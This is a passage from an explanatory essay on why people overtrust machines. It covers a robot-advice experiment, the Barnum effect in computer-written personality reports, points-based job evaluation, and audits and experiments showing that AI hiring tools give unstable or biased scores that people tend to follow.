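When the robot agreed, participants nearly always kept their answer. When it disagreed, they switched 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The formula for the value of a disagreement shows how bad a bargain this was. Because the robot agreed or disagreed at random, its own accuracy, *a*, was 50%. The participants' accuracy, *h*, was 72.1%, and the share of disagreements, *d*, was 50%:

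**x/d = 1/2 + (0.5 − 0.721)/(2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28**

The robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements, so participants with no particular reason to doubt their own answer should have kept it.

Participants evidently had some sense, however, of which answers were shaky. In a hundred disagreements, they would have started with about 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Their switch rate and final accuracy imply that they gave up about 38 of the right answers and corrected about 20 of the wrong ones, ending with 54 right. Switching on a random 58 would have left them with only about 46. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence had averaged 49 in the answers they gave up and 66 in those they kept despite the robot's disagreement. Still, switching would have been worthwhile only if they had doubted their answers far more than they did.

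Holbrook and colleagues point out that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. That inference was harder than it sounds, because with two options, a perfect adviser disagrees with people exactly as often as they are wrong. Participants who thought they were mostly guessing would have expected even a perfect robot to disagree in about six rounds out of 12, as this one did. Only people who knew they were right 72% of the time would have expected three or four disagreements and wondered about the others. So participants overtrusted the robot, but they had little evidence that it was unreliable, much less than the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had about his ship's navigation system.

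### With and without a body

In the first experiment, some participants met a life-sized robot with a moving face and gestures, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Those who met it in person rated it slightly more intelligent (4.1 against 3.9 on a five-point scale) but did not follow it significantly more often.

Both versions were very humanlike, so Holbrook and colleagues ran a second experiment online, with 423 people and a greater contrast between the machines. One group had the humanoid robot. A second group had an inert machine with a camera but no face or gestures, which reacted to their choices in the same words as the robot. A third group had a machine that looked like the second group's but gave its opinion only in a text box.

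| Machine | Rated humanlike (1–5) | Rated intelligent (1–5) | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke and gestured | 2.6 | 4.0 | 67.9% |
| Plain machine that spoke | 2.5 | 4.2 | 68.9% |
| Plain machine with a text box | 2.3 | 4.0 | 65.1% |

People switched more often than in the first experiment, and their accuracy in disagreements fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. The machines that talked during the task had a small but statistically reliable advantage over the one with the text box. The face, body and gestures seem to have added nothing. For the decision to fire, only the humanoid had an advantage, and it was right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

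Even the machine with the text box first explained the task aloud, so a completely silent machine might have had less influence. A bigger limitation, judging by the ratings in the table, is that the three designs barely changed how humanlike people thought the machines were and did not reliably change how intelligent they thought them. The experiment therefore cannot show much about whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people follow it.

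In both experiments, people who rated the machine as more intelligent switched to its answer more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants relied on the machine because they thought it was competent, and were not merely deferring to it as an authority. In the second experiment, participants also rated the machines as better at the task than themselves. These results are the best evidence so far that attributing intelligence to a machine affects how much people rely on it, but they show only a correlation. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, when those who had just taken a machine's advice several times had a motive to describe it as clever. And people can call a machine intelligent and mean only that it tends to be right, not that it thinks.

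### Stated trust and actual decisions

Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared a computer, a virtual character and a human as partners in a cooperative task. People reported more trust in the more humanlike partners but were no more likely to take their advice. Only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. Kulms (2018), in *Trust in interdependent and task-oriented human-computer cooperation*, had developed games for such experiments, in which a person and a computer solve a puzzle similar to Tetris together. In a game like that, players can often judge a suggested move by looking at where the piece would go, so they have less need to judge the adviser by its appearance.

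The drivers with the two satnav voices fit this pattern fairly well. The voice affected how confident they felt, but most of them followed the device. Iris fits less well, since it reliably affected how calmly people took a crash, but its effect on the trust they reported was uncertain. No study here has shown that humanlike design has a large effect on decisions to follow wrong advice. Even if the averages are taken at face value, written hints had about two-thirds as much influence as the human voice in the quiz, and the machine with the text box had about 96% as much influence as the humanoid in the drone simulation. Removing every humanlike feature from the machines in the simulation would have prevented only a small part of the harm.

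Seeing a mind in a machine may still affect whether people follow it. People can imagine that a machine knows things even when it has no face, just as they saw motives in Heider and Simmel's triangles. Participants rated even the machine with the text box 2.8 out of 5 on average for seeming alive. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people start by treating such machines as somewhat human and need mental effort to stop, and that a difficult memory task leaves them little capacity for that effort. If so, all three groups may have followed a machine in which they saw some kind of mind. A test of this would need to change what people believe about a machine without changing its appearance or advice, for instance by explaining to half of them how it classifies an image.

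The studies also made machines humanlike in different ways. Waytz and colleagues used a name, a gender and a voice, while Holbrook and colleagues used a body, gestures and spoken reactions. A 2025 review by Reuter, Kirchhoff and colleagues, *To trust or not to trust a human(-like) AI*, found that researchers defined and measured anthropomorphism very inconsistently. A null result for a robot's physical presence is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a voice, and vice versa.

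The kind of advice probably matters too. Schreuter and colleagues describe experiments by Nicholas Hertz in which people conformed more to humanlike advisers on social tasks. They also describe an earlier experiment by Hertz and Eva Wiese in which physical likeness to a human made no difference. Holbrook and colleagues similarly expect a humanlike robot to have a greater advantage when people are judging what someone else intends, because a machine that can smile and make eye contact may seem to understand people. Remembering a symbol on a photograph or finding the way to a motorway doesn't require that understanding.

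## Why people believe computer-written personality reports

People will accept a personality report as an accurate portrait of themselves even when everyone else in the room has received the same text, though such a report seems to require an understanding of the person it describes. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, whose recipe for a successful circus was to have a little something for everybody. According to *L'effet Barnum* (Danis, 1980), the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed the name in 1956 to stigmatise clinical descriptions that seemed successful only because they were so general.

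### Forer's classroom demonstration

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) recalled meeting a nightclub graphologist who thought his handwriting analyses must be scientific because his clients agreed with them. Forer, a clinical psychologist, suggested that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

Forer showed this with the 39 students in his introductory psychology class, who had asked to take a personality test he had designed. It covered hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes. A week after they took it, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. A quiz that day let him seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious, and nobody noticed that all the sketches were identical. He had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

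The statements included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". Another described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others, which covered both possibilities. The students rated the sketch and the test from 0 to 5. Of the 39 students, 34 gave the sketch a 4 or a 5, and 38 gave the test a 4 or a 5. Both ratings averaged about 4.3.

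The students rejected some of the statements, marking about ten of the 13 as true on average. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. They went wrong when they went on to judge the test itself. One student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. Across the class, Forer found no significant relationship between how many statements students accepted and how highly they rated the test.

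Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. Three weeks later he asked 32 of the students to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 now remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer thought the students who remembered a lower rating were protecting their self-esteem.

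### What a good fit is worth

Suppose that a statement is true of 90% of people, and that somebody thinks a test is as likely to be worthless as to work. If the test works, its statements are true of the person 95% of the time. If it is worthless and prints the same statement for everybody, the statement is still true 90% of the time. Finding that it fits should therefore raise the person's confidence in the test only from 50% to about 51%:

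0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

If the statement were true of only 10% of people, finding that it fits would be much better evidence. The same calculation, with 0.10 in place of 0.90, gives about 90%. But the two statements may feel equally accurate to somebody they both fit, because people can't tell from a feeling of recognition how many others would share it.

Adding more statements of the same kind helps less than one might expect. In a stock report of 13 statements, each true of 90% of people, nearly 12 will be true of the average reader. If the statements are independent, all 13 will be true of about one person in four. By contrast, 13 independent statements each true of half the population would all be true of only one person in 8,192.

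It is a little unfair to call Forer's students gullible. Dickson and Kelly point out that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and there is nothing to compare them with. The psychologist Christopher Layne, whom Danis quotes, made the same point by defining the effect as people rating accurate descriptions of themselves as accurate. Most of the students probably did sometimes doubt their decisions, but they were wrong to think that Forer's test had detected this.

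When asked, people can often tell whether a personality report is specific to them or just accurate. Dickson and Kelly describe a study by Roger Greene in which students rated a stock report as an accurate description of their personality, but not of them as unique individuals. The students recognised that it would suit their classmates just as well. People who aren't asked tend to treat accuracy as a sign that the test works.

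### Picking one's own report from several

A better test is to give people several reports, only one of which is based on their own answers, and ask them to pick it out. If there are five reports and the personality test is worthless, about 20 people in 100 will choose correctly by luck. Thirty or more correct choices would be good evidence that the reports differ in ways people can recognise. Stock statements don't help people choose, because they appear in every report or would fit equally well in any of them.

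According to Danis, Norman Sundberg found in 1955 that 44 people could not tell a report based on their own answers to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) from a stock report. The MMPI is a long questionnaire that psychologists use mainly to assess mental illness. Dickson and Kelly report that students did better when Greene and his colleagues asked them to choose between their own profile and its exact opposite. Final-year and graduate students could reliably pick their own. Second-year students failed in one experiment but succeeded in another, where they were better at recognising their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personality traits.

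Researchers have also compared ratings of genuine and false reports, which is easier but less direct. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, had students fill in a 240-item personality questionnaire and gave them feedback two or three weeks later. Each of the 243 students who came back got either a genuine summary or one that contradicted their results, flattered them or described all their traits as average. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for the genuine, flattering and average summaries, and 5 for the contradictory ones. The students noticed something wrong with the contradictory summaries, but a 5 on its own would suggest that the feedback was fairly accurate.

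*Computer assessment of personality* (Standing and Keays, 1986) reports an experiment in which 64 people indicated which of 66 traits they had. Three weeks later, they rated their own list, another person's list, or a computer-written profile based on either list. They rated descriptions of other people as highly as descriptions of themselves, and they believed the computer-written profiles no more than the plain lists of traits.

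People's ability to pick out their own report does not prove that a test is valid either. Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what it is said to. A test that asked "Do you worry a lot?" and then printed "You worry a lot" would produce reports that people could easily recognise but that told them nothing new. People may also fail to recognise a valid report because they do not know themselves well. To find out whether a score predicts how somebody will cope with stress, for example, researchers have to observe how people with different scores cope.

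### How a program turned scores into prose

Computer-written personality reports grew out of machines that scored tests. Moreland (1991), in *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations*, traces them to a group of psychologists and psychiatrists who decided in the late 1950s that computers could interpret scores as well as add them up. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, patients marked their answers to the MMPI on special cards. A computer read the cards, calculated a score on each scale and printed statements from a library of 62. Most of these statements were tied to a high score on a single scale. For example, a high anxiety score might produce the sentence "Mr. Jones reports that he is very anxious."

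Later programs combined scales. Scores on the MMPI have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One program printed the comment that a client "may keep problems to himself too much" only if all of the following were true:

- The scores on two scales that detect guarded answers were higher than the score on a third scale, which detects unusual answers.
- The score for unusual answers was below 55.
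- The scores for depression, paranoia and two other kinds of disturbance were below 65.
- At least one of several further scores was high, such as a hysteria score above 69.

A clerk following the list of rules could have produced the same sentence. Like ELIZA, the program printed stored phrases when certain conditions were met, and it formed no impression of the person. But its phrases depended on test scores, so they could give real information about the patient if the rules were good. Because the rules were rigid, a difference of one point on one scale could produce a very different report.

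Ideally, researchers derive the rules from statistics. Moreland's main example is David Lachar's program for a questionnaire about children, which described a child as impulsive if the child scored 80 or more on the delinquency scale. Clinicians had rated 68% of the children in Lachar's study as impulsive. The figure was 72% among children who scored between 80 and 89, and 100% among those who scored above 120. The description therefore had about a 72% chance of being right for a child who scored 85, compared with 68% for a child picked at random from the study. Even a sentence based on good statistics can mostly describe children who come to a clinic in general, rather than the particular child.

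Moreland counted only two programs on the market whose rules came from statistics in this way. For each of the others, an expert had written the rules, partly from research and partly from experience. The libraries of sentences also grew. One commercial MMPI service had more than 30,000, and the prose could read like a letter from a colleague.

### The dispute of 1986

From 1965 a drug company's subsidiary sold MMPI reports by mail, using a program by the psychologist Raymond Fowler. The service ran for 17 years, and about a quarter of the eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States used it. Many competitors followed. According to *Guidelines for Computer Testing*, the American Psychological Association began to get several calls a week from members with questions or complaints about computerised testing. The association published guidelines in 1986.

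Matarazzo (1986) argued in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations* that computer-written reports had not met even the most primitive scientific tests of validation. He thought they had considerable potential and might one day validly describe a unique human being. Until then, he wanted only trained clinicians to use them, as a tool and not as a substitute for training. He also warned that courts and legislators would step in if psychologists did not fix the problems themselves. He subtitled the paper "all mean and no sigma". The mean is an average and sigma is the usual symbol for the spread around it, so he was complaining that a printout described a typical patient and ignored how much patients differ.

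Fowler and James Butcher, who had also developed an MMPI program, replied that Matarazzo's critique was "all sigma and no meaning". Fowler had defended such programs since 1969. He argued that a computer could store far more research than a psychologist could remember and retrieve it more reliably, and that the expert who wrote the rules usually knew more about the test than the average psychologist. Moreland, who worked for a company that sold test reports, thought that cheap microcomputers had since weakened the argument about expertise, presumably because they let almost anybody write and sell a program. He also observed that clinicians' interpretations were a poor standard for judging programs, because their validity was low enough that a program could disagree with a clinician and still be right.

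The programs' developers defended them by relying heavily on studies in which clinicians rated reports about their own patients. These studies often repeated Forer's mistake, with clinicians in place of students. Lachar even told his raters to count a paragraph as accurate if they had no information about it. In Chase's study, clinicians preferred two MMPI services to a third, complaining about its clumsy English. But when Chase compared the reports with separate ratings by people who knew the patients or their histories, the third service's reports matched best.

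Butcher himself had recognized the problem by 1978, when he compared such studies to a rookie policeman who shows a witness a single photograph of the suspect, rather than a line-up, and asks whether this is the culprit.

Moreland and a colleague, Onstad, came close to providing one. They gave eight clinicians 86 pairs of reports from Butcher's program. In each pair, one report was based on the patient's own scores and the other on a different but similar set. The clinicians did not know which was which.

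| Part of the report | Rated accurate, patient's own scores | Rated accurate, similar scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answers could be trusted | 90% | 79% |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% |
| Relations with other people | 80% | 61% |
| Stability of behaviour | 90% | 75% |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% |

Across all sections, clinicians rated 82% of the genuine ones and 60% of the decoys as accurate. The genuine reports clearly reflected something about individual patients, especially their symptoms and diagnosis. But a clinician who saw only the genuine report could not have known how accurate another patient's report would also have seemed. The decoys were based on similar scores, so the gap would probably have been wider with reports chosen at random.

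A program that interpreted people's responses to inkblots did much worse. In *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, Prince and Guastello (1990) had four psychiatrists rate real and bogus reports about 12 of their outpatients. They calculated that the program had only 5% discriminating power for any one patient and that 60% of its statements merely described typical outpatients. Twelve patients are too few to settle how good the program was, but the contrast with Butcher's supports Matarazzo's demand that each product be shown to work. Companies were already selling the reports in 1986, when hardly anybody had made such a comparison.

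### Does the computer add authority?

Forer's students believed a generic, typed personality report from their teacher, so such reports can convince people without a computer. People might still find a report more convincing if they think a computer wrote it. To test this, researchers gave people the same text and varied only the stated source.

Danis expected the computer to make a difference. She gave 44 people in Quebec a sham personality test. Half took it at computer terminals and later received a printout, which they believed the computer had written after analysing their answers. The others took it on paper and received a handwritten report, supposedly by the experimenter. Half of each group got a favourable report and half an unfavourable one, making four groups of 11. *Barnum meets the computer* (Danis and Baillargeon, 1984) appears to report the same experiment.

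The table gives the average ratings on a nine-point scale. They combine how well people thought the report described them and how well they thought it described most people. (The two favourable figures follow from the other averages that Danis gives.)

| | Computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Unfavourable report | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The computer made no detectable difference. A rough calculation from Danis's figures suggests that any overall advantage for the computer was probably no more than about 0.6 points, whereas favourable reports scored about 1.7 points higher than unfavourable ones. She had also predicted that people would accept bad news more readily from a computer. The unfavourable reports differed by 0.4 points in that direction, which could easily be chance, but with groups of 11 she could have missed a moderate effect.

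Other experiments had similar results. Dickson and Kelly report that Snyder and Larson compared computer printouts with handwritten reports in 1972 and found that people rated the printouts as slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. In 1975 Orpen and Jamotte told people that a computer, a psychologist or a fellow student had analysed their test. The average rating was 3.48 for both the computer and the psychologist, and none of the differences was significant.

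Rutledge (1995), in *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures*, asked 35 students in Alaska to rate how much confidence they would place in three sources. On a ten-point scale, they gave a psychologist with a doctorate 7.2, a clinician with a master's degree 5.5 and a computer 4.9. Rutledge then gave them stock personality reports, each supposedly from one of the three. The source had no detectable effect on how accurate or personal they found the reports. With about a dozen students per source, the study could have detected only a large effect, but the differences in stated confidence were quite large. As with Dietvorst's forecasters, what people said about a source in general did not predict how they responded to its work.

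Students with more confidence in testing as a whole did rate their reports as more accurate. Those with above-average confidence in the three sources combined gave a rating of 86%, compared with 72% for the rest. People who expect a psychological test to work may read its report more generously, regardless of who or what they are told wrote it.

### Flattery, "for you" and the tester's status

Whether a report is flattering affects people's belief in it more reliably than whether it is said to come from a computer. Dickson and Kelly found that in nearly all the studies people accepted favourable reports more readily than unfavourable ones. Danis's participants thought a favourable report described them better (7.3) than it described most people (5.7), but that an unfavourable one fitted themselves and others about equally.

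People may believe flattering statements partly because those statements are true of more people, and not only out of vanity. For example, most people are fairly considerate to their friends and few are cruel to them. Rutledge, who found no significant effect of flattery, cites a 1987 review by Furnham and Schofield as suggesting that researchers may have confused how favourable a statement is with how many people it fits. Separating the two would require flattering statements that are true of few people and unflattering ones that are true of many, which Danis notes are hard to find.

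People are also more likely to accept a report if they think somebody prepared it for them. Snyder and Larson told some participants that a description had been written specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. Both groups read the same description, but the first group rated it as more accurate. Most later studies found the same effect, or at least a tendency in that direction. A program can produce this effect just by printing the reader's name at the top of a stock report.

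The tester's status matters mainly when the report is unfavourable. Danis describes an experiment by Halperin and colleagues in which the supposed tester was either a psychologist who directed a mental health centre, a student with a master's degree, or an undergraduate. People accepted favourable reports equally from all three, but they were less willing to accept an unfavourable report from the undergraduate. The status of the test itself hardly matters. In a study that Dickson and Kelly cite, people gave an average rating of 4.06 to a report that supposedly came from a valid personality test and 3.84 to one from a satirical test. The difference was not significant, though the groups had only 16 and 13 people.

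One explanation for these results is that people think they can check a personality report for themselves. A driver cannot see what lies beyond the next hill, so it makes sense to consider how good the navigation system's information is likely to be. But somebody who reads "At times you have serious doubts" remembers some doubts and sees no need to ask how the author could know. Checking an unflattering statement is less comfortable, and people may then question the author's competence.

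The comparisons also bear on whether people need to see a mind in the machine before they believe it. If belief in a report depended on thinking that its author understood the reader, people should have believed a psychologist more than a 1970s computer, but the experiments found no such difference. Participants may have thought the computer understood them too, since nobody asked them about this. But the result was the same with fellow students and with a newsstand astrologer's sentences, and all these reports contained statements that fit most people.

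### Personality feedback from AI

Computers now write fluent reports without a library of stored sentences, so the old results may no longer hold. The closest recent evidence comes from the experiment with invented investment predictions. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) further analyses its 238 participants. Those who believed the astrological and personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Belief was stronger among people with paranormal beliefs or a positive attitude to AI, and weaker among conscientious people. A reflective style of thinking made no significant difference.

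As in the older studies, Lee found that the AI label gave no advantage over psychology, while flattery mattered a great deal. But the experiment does not repeat Danis's comparison, because it did not include a human author and its predictions were about how people would invest.

People may even rate feedback lower when they recognise that a machine wrote it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers received feedback from a large language model, an expert or a fellow trainee and guessed who had provided it. They rated the model's feedback as fairer, more useful and more acceptable when they thought a human had written it. Perhaps they gave it lower ratings because they knew it came from a machine. They may also have assumed that feedback they liked came from a person. The feedback was about their teaching studies, not their personalities, so people might respond differently to an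 AI's account of their character.

Neither study gives reason to think that an AI label now makes a personality report more convincing than a psychologist's name would. The text itself may have become more convincing. A language model that has somebody's diary or messages can mention a quarrel with a sister or an abandoned degree, which no stock report could do. The person would easily pick that report out from several others. But those details would come from the person's own writing, so they would not show that the model's conclusions about the person's character were right.

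A report can also change how people see themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile of themselves and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those told they were dominant and fond of change rated themselves higher on these traits than those told the opposite. It is unclear whether they also behaved differently. Professional experience does not seem to protect people much from believing such reports. In 1958 Ross Stagner reported that personnel managers, whose companies may use such tests to choose staff, accepted stock reports about themselves as readily as students did.

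## Automated personality scores and job evaluation at work

A personnel manager who believes a stock personality report about himself harms nobody, but if the report persuades him to buy the test, he may start turning down good applicants because of it. Employers use some automated tools to score applicants, for instance on conscientiousness or fit with a vacancy. They also use automated scores in job evaluation, where they score the job itself, whoever holds it, to help decide what it should pay.

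### How a job gets its points

In the usual points method, an employer chooses a few factors, such as knowledge, responsibility and working conditions. Someone reads the job description and assigns the job a level on each factor, say from 1 to 5. Each level is worth a fixed number of points, and the total determines the job's pay grade. In a computerised version, a manager answers a questionnaire about the job, and the program works out the levels and adds up the points.

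The table compares two jobs under two invented schemes.

| Factor | Care assistant's level | Stock controller's level | Points per level, scheme 1 | Points per level, scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Responsibility for money and goods | 1 | 4 | 30 | 15 |
| Responsibility for people in one's care | 4 | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Working conditions | 3 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

Under scheme 1, the care assistant gets 255 points and the stock controller 285. Under scheme 2, they get 300 and 240. If the higher pay grade starts at 270 points, the two jobs swap grades, although their job descriptions are the same. The program adds correctly both times, but whoever chose the points decided how much looking after people is worth compared with looking after stock, and readers can't see that decision in the total. Employers may also choose points that reproduce what they already pay,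 in which case the scores carry any past underpayment of care work into the new grades.

In *My Life and Growth in Industrial-Organizational Psychology*, Stagner recalls setting up a job-classification programme for office staff at the Koppers Company in Pittsburgh during the Second World War. He found that people classed as "clerk" earned anywhere from $2,000 to $18,000 a year. Wage controls allowed pay rises only under established procedures, so he had to devise records to prove that the company had such procedures. An employer may therefore want a formal grade to justify its decisions, whether or not anybody trusts the grade.

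Overtrust is harder to define in job evaluation than in navigation, because drivers eventually find out whether the directions were right, but no later event reveals what a job was really worth. A manager can still rely too much on a computer's grade, for example by accepting one based on an out-of-date job description. Researchers could measure this by letting managers revise their own grades after seeing the computer's. In all the hiring experiments described below, people judged applicants, so the results do not show how far managers defer to computerised job evaluation. They could well defer to a different extent, because employees who think their grade is too low can complain, while rejected applicants often don't know that a program scored them.

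### How an applicant gets a score

A traditional personality questionnaire works much like job evaluation. An applicant rates statements such as "I finish what I start" from 1 to 5. A program reverses the ratings of statements that suggest low conscientiousness, such as "I often lose things", then adds up the ratings and compares the total with other people's. The questionnaire's designers have decided which statements count as signs of conscientiousness, and the employer decides the minimum acceptable score.

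Some newer tools need no questionnaire. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examines two of them, Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict an applicant's personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Both companies say they use machine learning, in which software finds statistical patterns in examples and applies them to new text. Neither company publishes its examples, so outsiders cannot check whose personalities the software learned from.

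Both tools score applicants on the four traits of the DiSC model: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness". Crystal's four scores always add up to 100, so raising one lowers at least one other. The DiSC website says its scores are not recommended for pre-employment screening.

The tools then compare each applicant with an ideal. An employer can describe the ideal personality or, with Humantic AI, supply the LinkedIn profile of someone it wants new hires to resemble. A company that uses its best salesman as the model assumes that his personality explains his sales and that the tool has captured it, but neither assumption is visible in a match score of 92. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, studied the marketing of three companies that sell AI hiring tools and argue that such tools help produce the "ideal candidate"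 they supposedly identify.

### Personnel managers and their own profiles

A personnel manager's account of a sales pitch prompted Stagner's 1958 demonstration. A salesman had offered the manager a system for selecting employees, apparently with no data to support it. Stagner wanted to teach such managers to ask for evidence. At a conference for personnel executives in Illinois, he gave them a very short personality test and promised results the next day.

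On the second day, each manager received a folded sheet with his name on the outside in red. Inside were the stock statements that Forer had used on his students, some of them circled in red pencil as if for that manager alone. Stagner mentioned confidentiality to discourage them from comparing sheets. About 80% voted that the description was highly accurate. He then let them compare, and they discovered the sheets were all identical. Once they had quietened down, he handed out their real results and talked about validation. In January 1978, two of his graduate students repeated the exercise with personnel managers in Detroit and got much the same result.

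The managers voted in a room full of colleagues, so some may have gone along with the majority. They were also judging themselves, not deciding whether to hire someone. But a manager considering a personality test can easily try it on himself first, and the Barnum effect makes that a very poor way to assess it. Crystal based its advertised accuracy of 80% partly on ratings and endorsements from its own users, and those ratings have the same weakness as the vote in Illinois.

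A better way to check a test is to change its input. Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect* describes a computerised version of the classroom trick that students can take repeatedly, trying different answers. Some do, but a surprising number still rate the description as very accurate. A genuine test's report should change when the answers change, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. Rhea and colleagues tested the second requirement.

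### The same person in another file format

Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in computing and data science at New York University, who supplied résumés, LinkedIn profiles and in some cases Twitter accounts. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the researchers ran these through both tools, changing one thing at a time as far as they could. They then calculated how closely two sets of scores agreed in ranking the same people. A correlation of 1 means the order was identical, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Following a well-known textbook, the researchers took 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard for tests used to make important decisions about individuals.

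The table gives the range of correlations across the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé's file format | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| A LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| A LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé | 0.23–0.53 | 0.18–0.71 |
| The same résumé, a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| The person's LinkedIn profile, 7–10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

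Crystal gave some students quite different scores when it received their résumé as plain text instead of a PDF. Using the PDF raised the steadiness score from around 30 to around 60 for two students and roughly halved it for two others.

Humantic AI handled file formats well but not LinkedIn addresses. When a résumé contained one, the tool apparently used the information on LinkedIn and ignored the résumé. It also stored the accompanying email address. When the researchers later submitted documents that were blank except for such an email address, the tool returned the same personality scores as before. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a person the student had named as a reference. If that person had later applied for a job through Humantic AI, the employer might have received the student's scores.

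Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. Their reasoning rests on a standard result in the theory of testing. Suppose that every score is a true value plus a random error, and that scores from résumés and scores from LinkedIn measure a trait equally well. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then the share of the variation that comes from the trait itself. For Crystal's dominance scores, this was 0.233, or about 23%. The score's correlation with job performance cannot then be higher than the square root of that share:

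√0.233 ≈ 0.48

The score's correlation with job performance would reach 0.48 only if dominance completely determined performance. If the true correlation between dominance and performance were 0.2, the score's correlation with performance would be about 0.2 × 0.48, or 0.10, which is too low to be of much use.

A résumé score and a LinkedIn score might disagree because one is accurate and the other is worthless. But both tools let employers rank applicants from different sources in a single list, so an employer would be comparing accurate scores with worthless ones and couldn't tell which were which. Even a perfectly stable score can be useless, since a program that scored people by the length of their surname would pass every check in the table.

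The audit has some weaknesses. The students may have found jobs and rewritten their LinkedIn profiles over the months, although a new job title should make little difference to a measure of personality. The researchers also ran some of the Humantic AI comparisons four months apart. All the participants were technical students, and both products may have changed since 2021. The researchers did not examine the written profiles that accompany the scores, and employers may well find those profiles more persuasive than the numbers.

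### Glasses, a bookshelf and a Wikipedia article

Journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a similar test of a video interview tool in 2021. The tool, made by the Munich start-up Retorio, produced a personality profile from an applicant's voice, words, gestures and facial expressions. According to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the team made several hundred clips. In some, an actress wore different outfits but answered interview questions with the same words and in the same manner. For others, video producers took recordings of a more varied group of people and changed only one feature of the picture or sound, which kept the performance exactly the same.

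Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* summarises the results. The actress got a lower score for conscientiousness when she wore glasses and a much lower one for neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. A bookshelf or a picture in the background made one man score much higher for conscientiousness and lower for neuroticism. When the producers darkened a Black woman's video, her score for agreeableness fell and her score for neuroticism rose. Changes to the sound made little difference.

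The altered recordings are the stronger evidence, because even a good actress can't give exactly the same answer twice. Retorio replied that the assessment takes such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview". Human interviewers may think better of somebody who sits in front of books, but companies sell these tools as more objective than human interviewers, and Retorio's reply undermines that claim.

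MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes a cruder test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who also worked on the audit of Crystal and Humantic AI. She applied for an invented office job through two interview tools and answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English, compared with 8.5 when she spoke English. MyInterview rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants.

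MyInterview also gave the employer a transcript, in which the software had turned her German into English nonsense beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". A psychologist who worked with the company explained that the software had inferred her personality from her voice, not from what she said. One applicant's case can't show how often such tools fail, but a manager who read even the first line of the transcript would have had excellent evidence against the score, much as the trucker in Arizona had warning signs.

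Retorio's co-founder defended the product by saying that it assists people and does not filter applicants automatically. This defence works only if the people who see the scores are willing to overrule them.

### Do people overrule a biased recommendation?

*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what such a review achieves in *No Thoughts Just AI*.

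The analysis covered the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate had worked in a different occupation. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and cultural societies signalled their race.

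In the first round, participants had no help. In the other three, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. One set recommended one white and one non-white candidate, another moderately favoured one group, and a third recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose two from one group and one from the other.

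The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose both white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

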